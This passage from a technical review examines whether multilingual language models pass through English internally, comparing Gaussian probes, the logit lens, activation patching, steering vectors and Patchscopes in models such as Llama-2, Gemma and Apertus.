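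Agreement between the probes stayed low throughout training for both models, even as each probe's results changed. In OLMo-2, the Gaussian probe was confident at the earliest version, while the decoding probe became confident only over the first 20 to 30% of training. The decoding probe also confidently assigned the wrong language to a moderate and slowly growing share of prompts, which the Gaussian probe rarely did. One explanation is that the model separates languages early but keeps a preference for English in the part of its hidden states that affects token scores.

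In Apertus, the results of both probes changed sharply between about 20 and 40% of training. Their dominance in the late layers then reached about 0.9, but agreement between them was even lower than in OLMo-2. Each probe usually had a clear top language, so near ties like the one in the Turkish example cannot explain most of the disagreement.

An English bias in the lens probably cannot explain the probes' disagreement either. In the finished Apertus, both probes gave English little probability in the late layers on the exam questions. The Gaussian probe's highest-scoring language was often neither English nor the language of the question. For those questions, the researchers had fitted the Gaussian probe on PUD sentences, which come from news and Wikipedia, so it may have assigned unfamiliar states to languages whose states are widely scattered. That would not explain the low agreement on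 the PUD sentences. In this model, the disagreement therefore seems to be about how to identify languages in general, and replacing the lens with a Gaussian probe would not resolve it.

### A probe that learns the language of the input

The Gaussian probe is limited by how researchers fit it. If a model converts Chinese text into something very close to English at layer 20, researchers fit the Chinese Gaussian to those converted states. Their resemblance to English then becomes part of what the probe treats as Chinese.

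In the three-coordinate flower example from the tuned lens, the state (3, −1, 1) favored English words in its second coordinate and was labeled Chinese in its third, and the logit lens returned "flower". If English text produces the state (3, −1, −1), which differs only in the label, the lens still returns "flower". A Gaussian probe, however, separates the two languages by the label. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in that coordinate, it gives the Chinese state a posterior probability of over 99.9% for Chinese. The two results describe different coordinates, so both are correct.

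This is more than a quirk of the example. The usual way to fit a Gaussian chooses the mean and covariance that make the training states as probable as possible. No other Gaussian of the same kind can fit the Chinese states better on average, including the English one. For the $n$ Chinese states $h_j$ used for fitting, this means

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \frac{\mathcal{N}(h_j; \mu_{\text{zh}}, \Sigma_{\text{zh}})}{\mathcal{N}(h_j; \mu_{\text{en}}, \Sigma_{\text{en}})} \geq 0$$

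If the model's Chinese and English states were identical, the two Gaussians would be too, and both languages would score equally. Individual states can still score higher for English, and so can new text, as in Aya-23. But the probe cannot score English higher on average, in this logarithmic sense, for the Chinese data it was fitted on. Shani and Basirat fitted and scored their probe on the same 100 sentences per language, so the lack of a strong pull toward English is weak evidence against an English stage.

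### Language, script or tokens?

The probe may also identify a language by its spelling. In the middle layers of BLOOM, Shani and Basirat's probe correctly classified 84% of Icelandic words but only 44% of English ones. BLOOM's listed training data doesn't include Icelandic, so Icelandic is unlikely to be its latent language. A simpler explanation is that its tokenizer splits Icelandic words unusually. The probe also classified 37% of Czech words as Icelandic. The two languages are not closely related, but both have many accented letters and are absent from the listed training data.

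The Hindi results support the same conclusion. In mGPT, the probe assigned 15 to 35% of the words in every other language to Hindi. Shani and Basirat call this only "slightly higher" than the rate for other languages, though the comparable figures for English are all below 5%. They suggest Hindi's script, punctuation or fragmented tokenization could be responsible. Hindi states may also be more scattered, which could lead the probe to assign states from other languages to the Hindi Gaussian.

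The words that the probe most confidently assigned to another language were usually punctuation marks or names. Shani and Basirat compared English and French more closely and found that the nouns in this group were mostly cognates such as "décennie" ("decade") or loanwords such as "club". The models may process these words similarly in both languages because they look alike, without translating one language into the other.

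A single punctuation mark can affect geometric comparisons. Wang and colleagues compared hidden states for the same question in different languages, using the last token of a prompt that ends with a colon. In Llama-2, the states were already very similar in the early layers because the prompts ended in the same colon token, except in Chinese and Japanese, which use a different colon. Similarity between languages peaked at about 0.8 in the middle layers, where it depended more on whether the questions had the same answer. The shared colon explains the early similarity better than the later similarity.

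Other studies also find that geometry partly follows script and vocabulary. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) examined 88 languages in XLM-R, an older model trained to fill in missing words. Languages clustered more by script in the early layers and the last one, and loosely by family in the middle. The languages' means also differed along directions that encode which tokens each language uses, so a probe based on those means still partly depends on vocabulary. Verma and colleagues shuffled the words in each sentence and found that most of the units associated with a language stayed the same, so those units cannot depend much on grammar. The overlap was often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese and Thai.

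Gurgurov and colleagues showed that the geometry of hidden states can separate even two scripts of the same language. In Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes distinguished native-script Hindi and Arabic from their Latin-letter versions almost perfectly in the later layers. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers, which is odd because the two versions have very different tokens from the start.

Script is only part of the explanation, however. In Karne's experiments with Gemma, unrelated Serbian sentences in different alphabets had a 28% overlap, compared with 19% for unrelated Serbian and English sentences. The two Serbian versions share no tokens, so some information about the language itself must survive the change of alphabet.

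Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that a representation probe could confuse language with script, tokenization or subject matter, but say their results were consistent across exam subjects. This helps to rule out subject matter but not script or tokenization, because science and history questions in Hindi use the same letters. The team also added languages that share a script or family with others on the list, such as Marathi, which shares Hindi's script, and the curves kept their general shape. Those curves are averages, so they do not show whether the probe mistook Marathi for Hindi.

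A more direct check would fit the Serbian Gaussian only on Cyrillic text and then test the probe on Serbian in Latin letters, with English and Russian among the other candidates. If the probe labelled the Latin text as English, it would mainly be tracking script.

Another option is to keep the spelling fixed and change only the language. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) uses strings that are valid in more than one closely related language and tests whether cues about the language change the strings' hidden states. A representation probe that could tell from context which language such a string was in would have to use more than its letters and tokens.

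### When languages converge, which language is it?

Even a perfect measure of distance would not identify the model's latent language. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) plotted 1,000 sentences in each of five languages at every layer of Llama-3-8B. The languages occupied separate regions in the early layers, moved together toward the middle and separated again at the end. The paper assumes, based on earlier work including that of Wendler and colleagues, that the shared region is mainly English. Shani and Basirat found a similar pattern in their models but concluded that the shared region belongs to no particular language.

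Distance alone cannot distinguish between these interpretations because it is symmetric. If French and English states become more alike, the distance between them does not show which language's states moved toward the other's. Calling the shared region English would require showing that the other languages' states come to contain information specific to English, rather than only a meaning common to all of them.

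Bayazit and colleagues write that they can document the disagreement between probes but "cannot adjudicate" which of them, if any, best reflects the model's internal computation, because nobody can observe a latent language directly. They tested decoder-only models, and the recent ones were all similar in size. They also did not change the models' hidden states to see how the output would respond.

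## What do patching and steering show that a lens cannot?

A lens or a Gaussian probe can show that English can be extracted from a hidden state, but not that the later layers use it. An intervention changes the hidden state before the remaining layers run. If the answer changes, those layers must depend on something the intervention altered.

A lens can miss a variable that affects the answer, or show one that has no effect on it. In the three-coordinate flower example, the lens does not show $t$, the language in which the answer is due, yet changing $t$ from 1 to −1 would change the answer from 花 to "flower". If a model's later layers discarded the old value of $g$, the lean toward English or Chinese words, and set a new one, the lens would still show a lean toward English in the middle layers, but changing that lean would not affect the answer.

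### Moving a book into a prompt about a lemon

All four researchers behind the original Llama-2 experiment took part in a follow-up that used activation patching. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, ran Llama-2-7B on two translation prompts at once, each with five worked examples. The donor prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book". The receiving prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". At one layer $j$, they copied the hidden state of the donor's last token into the last position of the receiving prompt:

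$$h^{(j)}_{\text{last}}(\text{receiving}) \leftarrow h^{(j)}_{\text{last}}(\text{donor})$$

The model then ran its remaining layers. Because the prompts differ in both concept and language, the answer shows which prompt each came from. Dumas and colleagues scored answers by their starting tokens, accepted all the synonyms listed in a multilingual dictionary, and excluded word pairs whose starting tokens overlapped. They averaged the results over 200 prompt pairs.

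| Layer of the patch | Most probable answer | Concept from | Language from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | Receiving prompt | Receiving prompt |
| 12 to about 16 | limone ("lemon" in Italian) | Receiving prompt | Donor prompt |
| About 16 to 31 | libro ("book" in Italian) | Donor prompt | Donor prompt |

The middle row is the most informative. By layer 12, the last position contains the answer's language, taken from the worked examples, but not yet the concept. The copied state therefore makes the answer Italian, while the later layers still get the concept "lemon" from the French word in the receiving prompt. From about layer 16, the last position also contains the concept, so the patch replaces both language and concept.

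Up to layer 11, the last position seems to hold little more than a marker for where the answer goes. Patching at these layers did not reduce accuracy when Dumas and colleagues used donor prompts with the same layout but random words in random languages.

On prompts with the same layout, Wendler and colleagues found that the logit lens returned almost uniform noise throughout the first half of Llama-2's layers. Yet that half includes layers 12 to 16, where the hidden state already contains the language of the answer in a form that later layers use.

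In Llama-2-7B, at least for single words, the output language is available before the concept. If the English phase continues after that point, the reason must be that the model has not yet applied that language to its token scores, rather than that the output language is still undetermined.

The order in which a model works out the language and the concept may depend on the model and the task. The stage with "lemon" in Italian was shorter or weaker in Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5, which suggests that these models work out the two closer together. Dumas and colleagues note that parallel research on recalling facts found the opposite order.

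### Does a concept keep its language?

None of these patches produced "book" in Chinese, which would combine the donor's concept with the receiving prompt's language. Dumas and colleagues obtained it by instead patching the last token of the word to be translated, copying its states from layer $j$ through all later layers. When $j$ was between 0 and 15, the Chinese word for "book" became highly probable. With a later starting layer, the patch came too late because the prompt's last position already contained "lemon".

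This result is compatible with two ways of encoding a word. In a separate encoding, the state for a concept $C$ in language $\ell$ is the sum of two parts that can vary independently:

$$z_{C,\ell} = z_C + z_\ell$$

A joint encoding has no such split. The German and Russian words for "book" produce different states, and the model needs a separate translation route for each pair of languages.

The two predict different results when a researcher averages the states for one concept over $k$ languages. Under the separate encoding, the average is

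$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{C,\ell_i} = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

If the model encodes concept and language separately, averaging preserves the concept, so the model should translate it as well as before. If it encodes them jointly, the average is a blend that belongs to no language, so the Chinese answer should become less probable.

When Dumas and colleagues averaged over German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian source words, the probability of the correct Chinese answer rose. Averaging over five prompts that used the same language pair but different worked examples did not raise it, so the gain came from the variety of languages. They compare the effect to a majority vote, in which four languages can outvote one whose word the model has represented badly. The gain also appeared in Llama-2-70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya-23-8B.

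The data clearly favour separate encoding over a fully joint one, but they do not rule out a mixture. Suppose each state has a shared part of length 3 and a part of length 1 that is specific to the word in that language and points in a different direction each time. Averaging five states keeps the shared part at 3 and shrinks the specific part to $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45. Translation would improve even though part of the encoding is joint. Dumas and colleagues allow for subtler entanglement of this kind, and tested only simple, picturable concepts, not words such as German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods).

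Another complication is that one of the five source words was Chinese, the language of the answer, so its state could have helped even under a joint encoding. A second experiment avoids this problem. Dumas and colleagues inserted averaged states into prompts that ask for a dictionary definition. For definitions in French, they averaged the states of Korean, Japanese, Estonian and Finnish words. Across their tests, the definitions were about as close to the dictionary's as those the model wrote when it saw the word itself, and sometimes closer.

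### Steering with English vectors

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* concludes instead that the models make their main choices of meaning in a space close to English. Part of its evidence comes from the logit lens. The researchers had four models write 720 sentences each and asked GPT-4o whether the tokens decoded at each word's position included an English equivalent. For Mandarin, they did for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B.

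Nouns and verbs passed through English more often than function words did. In the French story about the boat, the lens decoded "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote the French nouns, but it did not decode English equivalents of "du" and "le". Experiments on single nouns could not have found this difference.

The percentages are probably too high, because the grading was lenient. GPT-4o was instructed to accept "how" as a close synonym of Dutch "waarop" ("on which"), and a long list of decoded tokens makes an accidental match more likely. Some matches are also words spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in English and Dutch.

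The researchers then tested whether the models use these English-like states. They computed a steering vector for each topic by subtracting the hidden states of contrasting sentences from those of sentences about the topic. They multiplied this vector by a chosen strength and added it to the model's hidden states as it generated text. A second vector pushed the model toward the desired output language. The test covered 72 words, with ten sentences for computing vectors and ten prompts per word in each of five languages. Steering counted as successful if the new sentence contained the word and did not break down into stuttering.

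Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked best. Even when the prompt and output were in another language, they outperformed vectors computed in that language. The researchers argue that in a universal concept space, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

That argument assumes the vectors are equally good estimates. Each comes from a small set of sentences, so it contains the topic's direction plus some noise. If the model represents English more consistently because it was trained on more English text, the English vector will contain less noise. Suppose the topic has exactly the same direction in English and Dutch, with length 1, and the noise has length 0.3 in English and 0.66 in Dutch, at right angles to the topic and to each other. The cosine similarity with the true direction is then 0.96 for the English vector and 0.83 for the Dutch one. At the strength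 of 5 used in the study, both vectors push the state equally far toward the topic, but the Dutch vector also pushes it 3.3 units in irrelevant directions, compared with 1.5 for the English vector. The Dutch vector would cause more stuttering and fail more often, even though the concept space is neutral.

In this made-up case, the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.80. The study reports about 0.8 between topic vectors from different languages, which is compatible with a shared direction plus noise. However, adding a language vector increased the similarity, so some of the difference is systematic.

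Tokenization could make the noise worse. In Llama-3.1-70B, the study's words average 1.39 tokens in English, 1.80 in Mandarin and just over 2 in French, German and Dutch. In Mixtral, the Mandarin words average 3.52 tokens, and none is a single token. When a word is split, its early pieces may carry little of its meaning, so their states would dilute the vector. This can affect only the quality of the vectors. All the bars for a given output language count the same target words, so the spelling of those words cannot explain why English vectors outperform the others.

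Two checks would help separate these explanations. The first is to compute the Dutch vectors from more sentences. If the English vectors still work better when the number of sentences rises from ten to a hundred, random noise is not the cause. The second is to compare only words that are single tokens in both languages. The paper shows the steering results as a chart of averages, so readers can't make either comparison. It also cites concurrent research in which English vectors worked only as well as, or slightly better than, vectors from the output language.

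Choosing the best layers for each result also adds some uncertainty. On average, steering worked in 20 to 40% of layers, and English vectors were the least sensitive to the choice of layer. This could be because the space is English-centred or because the English vectors are less noisy.

Another of the study's experiments supports a separate encoding. The researchers mixed the hidden states of a question about a capital city in two languages:

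$$h = \alpha\, h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{English}}$$

As $\alpha$ changed, the language of the answer shifted, while accuracy generally stayed between the accuracies for the two original languages. The models were most likely to answer in English. This is evidence of a bias toward English output, but a model could have that bias even if its representation of the city were language-neutral.

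### Where patching and the lens disagree

Qian and Scherrer used both methods on Gemma-3-4b, so their results show more directly what each method misses. They chose passages that the model translated well in one direction and badly in another. They then copied the last-token state from the good run into the bad one, at a single layer and only for the first generated token.

A successful patch might transfer the sentence's content or only the intention to write in some language. To tell these apart, Qian and Scherrer compared four kinds of patch:

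- the state from the same sentence
- the state from a different sentence
- the average state over all good runs
- the difference between the average good and bad states, added to the existing state

Only the first of the four contains the sentence's own content. When the good run translated into English and the bad one into another language, all four worked almost equally well at layer 16. The output's overlap with the English reference translation rose by about 28 to 32 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 6 to 8 points at layer 15. So adding a single fixed vector was enough to turn the output into English.

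Multiple-choice reading questions give the clearest evidence that content follows one layer later. Their answers are letters from A to D, so the vocabulary of the passage's language cannot affect the score. Patching in the state from the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Patching in a state from a different question gave about 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

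For most targets other than English, the language became transferable only around layers 22 to 24. The same order appeared in two other models:

| Model | Switch to English | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | Layer 16 | Layer 17 | Layer 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Layer 18 | Layer 19 | Layer 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 24 |

The switch after patching at layer 16 shows that runs with English as their target already differ from the others at that layer. Qian and Scherrer call this early signal an English default, but the patch alone does not establish that. If every run had the same English signal, copying it from one run to another would change nothing. German also transferred early as a target, so the signal seems to cover other well-resourced languages in Latin script.

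This may also explain an apparent conflict with Dumas and colleagues, who found that language comes before the concept. Their main donor prompt had Italian as its output language, another well-resourced language in Latin script. Swapping the roles, with a Chinese donor prompt and an Italian receiving prompt, would test whether Chinese transfers as early as Italian did.

The case for a default depends more on the lens readings of English function words. In the runs into Nynorsk, the probability of these words rose from 0.012 to 0.47, then fell to 0.03. The table compares the lens and patching results for Gemma-3-4b.

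| Signal | Logit lens | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| English | Function words peak at layer 22 | Output switches to English at layers 15 to 17 in 68 to 94% of cases |
| Different script | For Russian, Cyrillic tokens rise from at most 10% at layer 23 to 38% at layer 24 | Up to 44% of outputs switch, mostly from layers 22 to 24 |
| Near-identical languages | Letters exclusive to one language separate from layer 24 | At most 12% of outputs switch |

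Both patching and the lens show a change around layers 16 and 24, but they differ on when English matters. Copying a state from an English-target run can determine the output at layer 16, where the lens gives English function words very little probability in Nynorsk-target runs. At layer 22 those words have almost half of the probability, yet the model still writes Nynorsk. A language signal can therefore be effective without a strong English reading, and a strong English reading doesn't reliably predict what the model will write. The comparison is indirect because the patched states come from English-target runs and the lens readings come from Nynorsk-target runs.

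Closely related languages show the opposite mismatch. From layer 24, the lens can distinguish Nynorsk from Swedish and Ukrainian from Russian, but copying the state rarely changes which one the model writes. The output language may still depend on other positions, such as those of the worked examples. The languages in each pair also share many words, so if a patch affects only the first token, the model may continue in the original language. As Qian and Scherrer point out, a failed patch does not show that the information is absent from the model.

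They found a similar mismatch with sparse autoencoders. A small number of features could easily express the difference between closely related languages, but not the switch to English. Adding or removing features linked to the two languages left English output at 0 to 5%, while copying states or adding the average difference produced it in 76 to 97% of cases. A researcher who looked only for readable features would have missed the signal with the larger effect.

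### Decoding a state with another prompt

Patching can also be used to read a hidden state. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) insert a state into a second prompt that encourages the model to put the state's content into words. The researcher chooses the second prompt, the position and layer at which to insert the state, and any transformation to apply to it first. The second prompt can also be run on a different model. The logit lens and the tuned lens are special cases of this method that send the state straight to the last layer.

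A simple version uses a prompt that repeats arbitrary tokens, in the form "A → A; B → B; ...", and puts the unknown state in the last position. The model should then repeat whatever that state represents. In four models, from layer 10 onward, this method predicted the final output better than the logit lens or a fitted affine map.

Patching can also use a prompt that elicits a description, which a lens that returns single tokens cannot produce. Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched in states from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in the model Vicuna-13B. With states from the first two layers, the output described a country in the United Kingdom. With the state from layer 5, it described the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and with the state from layer 6, it described Diana herself. Patchscopes can also generate a word that has no token of its own, piece by piece, which removes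 one disadvantage of languages with low vocabulary coverage.

However, the second prompt may decide the language of the answer. An English prompt that asks for descriptions will tend to produce English descriptions even if the patched state is language-neutral. Dumas and colleagues, for example, used English, Chinese and French prompts to get definitions in those languages from averaged states. Even the repetition prompt may favour English if its examples are English words, a possibility that Ghandeharioun and colleagues did not test.

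The prompt probably has limited influence once a state contains a definite language. Dumas and colleagues inserted states from their German-to-Italian prompts into a repetition prompt that included "king" and "hello". From layer 16, they could still decode the concept in Italian. The prompt is more likely to affect the output language when the state's language is unsettled. A researcher could insert the same state into repetition prompts made of English, Chinese and mixed examples, and attribute a language to the state only if that language appeared with all three.

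Patchscopes can also produce information that was not in the state. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the insertion may add it. For example, if a state contains only "British princess, famous", the model might supply Diana's name from memory. Information from the original prompt can reach the output only through the state, so the method shows what the model can work out from the state rather than what the state explicitly contains.

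### What an intervention leaves open

Most of these experiments still measure the outcome in vocabulary tokens. Dumas and colleagues count the French word "nuage" ("cloud") as correct as soon as the model favours its first piece, "nu", so differences in tokenization could distort a comparison of the heights of their Italian and Chinese curves. These differences matter much less when the researchers compare the probability of the same Chinese words under two patches, as in the averaging experiment. Qian and Scherrer reduced the problem further by identifying the language of whole generated sentences.

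Interventions can also create states that the model would never produce by itself. After the first patch in the book and lemon experiment, the last position holds "book" and Italian while the rest of the prompt still concerns "lemon" and Chinese. Averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector because they partly cancel, so Qian and Scherrer rescaled their averages to the usual length. Steering can push a state well outside its normal range, a risk acknowledged in the study of English vectors, which therefore included a check for stuttering. A model's response to an unusual state shows what its later layers can do, but they may not do the same in an ordinary run.

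The most serious limit for the question of English is that a shared code can lie close to English and still pass the tests for a neutral one. Suppose that every state contains the same lean toward English, $e$:

$$z_{C,\ell} = z_C + z_\ell + e$$

Neither averaging over languages nor replacing one concept with another changes $e$, so Dumas and colleagues would have obtained the same results whether $e$ was large or zero. Patching romanized input has the same limitation because it also copies whole states. These experiments therefore support a shared concept space but don't show where it lies relative to English.

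Removing the lean itself would be a more direct test. Let $d$ be the direction from the unembedding row for 花 to the row for "flower", rescaled to length 1. A researcher could remove that component from a middle-layer state:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

If we ignore the gains in the final normalization, the lens would then score the two words equally, while the rest of the state would stay the same. If the model depends on the English word to produce 花, then 花 should become less probable. If it works from the concept and the English lean is a by-product, 花 should stay as probable or become more so. Removing an equally large component in a random direction would show how much damage any removal of that size causes. Later layers might rebuild the lean after a single removal, so in Llama-2-70B the researcher would have to repeat the removal throughout layers 41 to 70, where "flower" leads.
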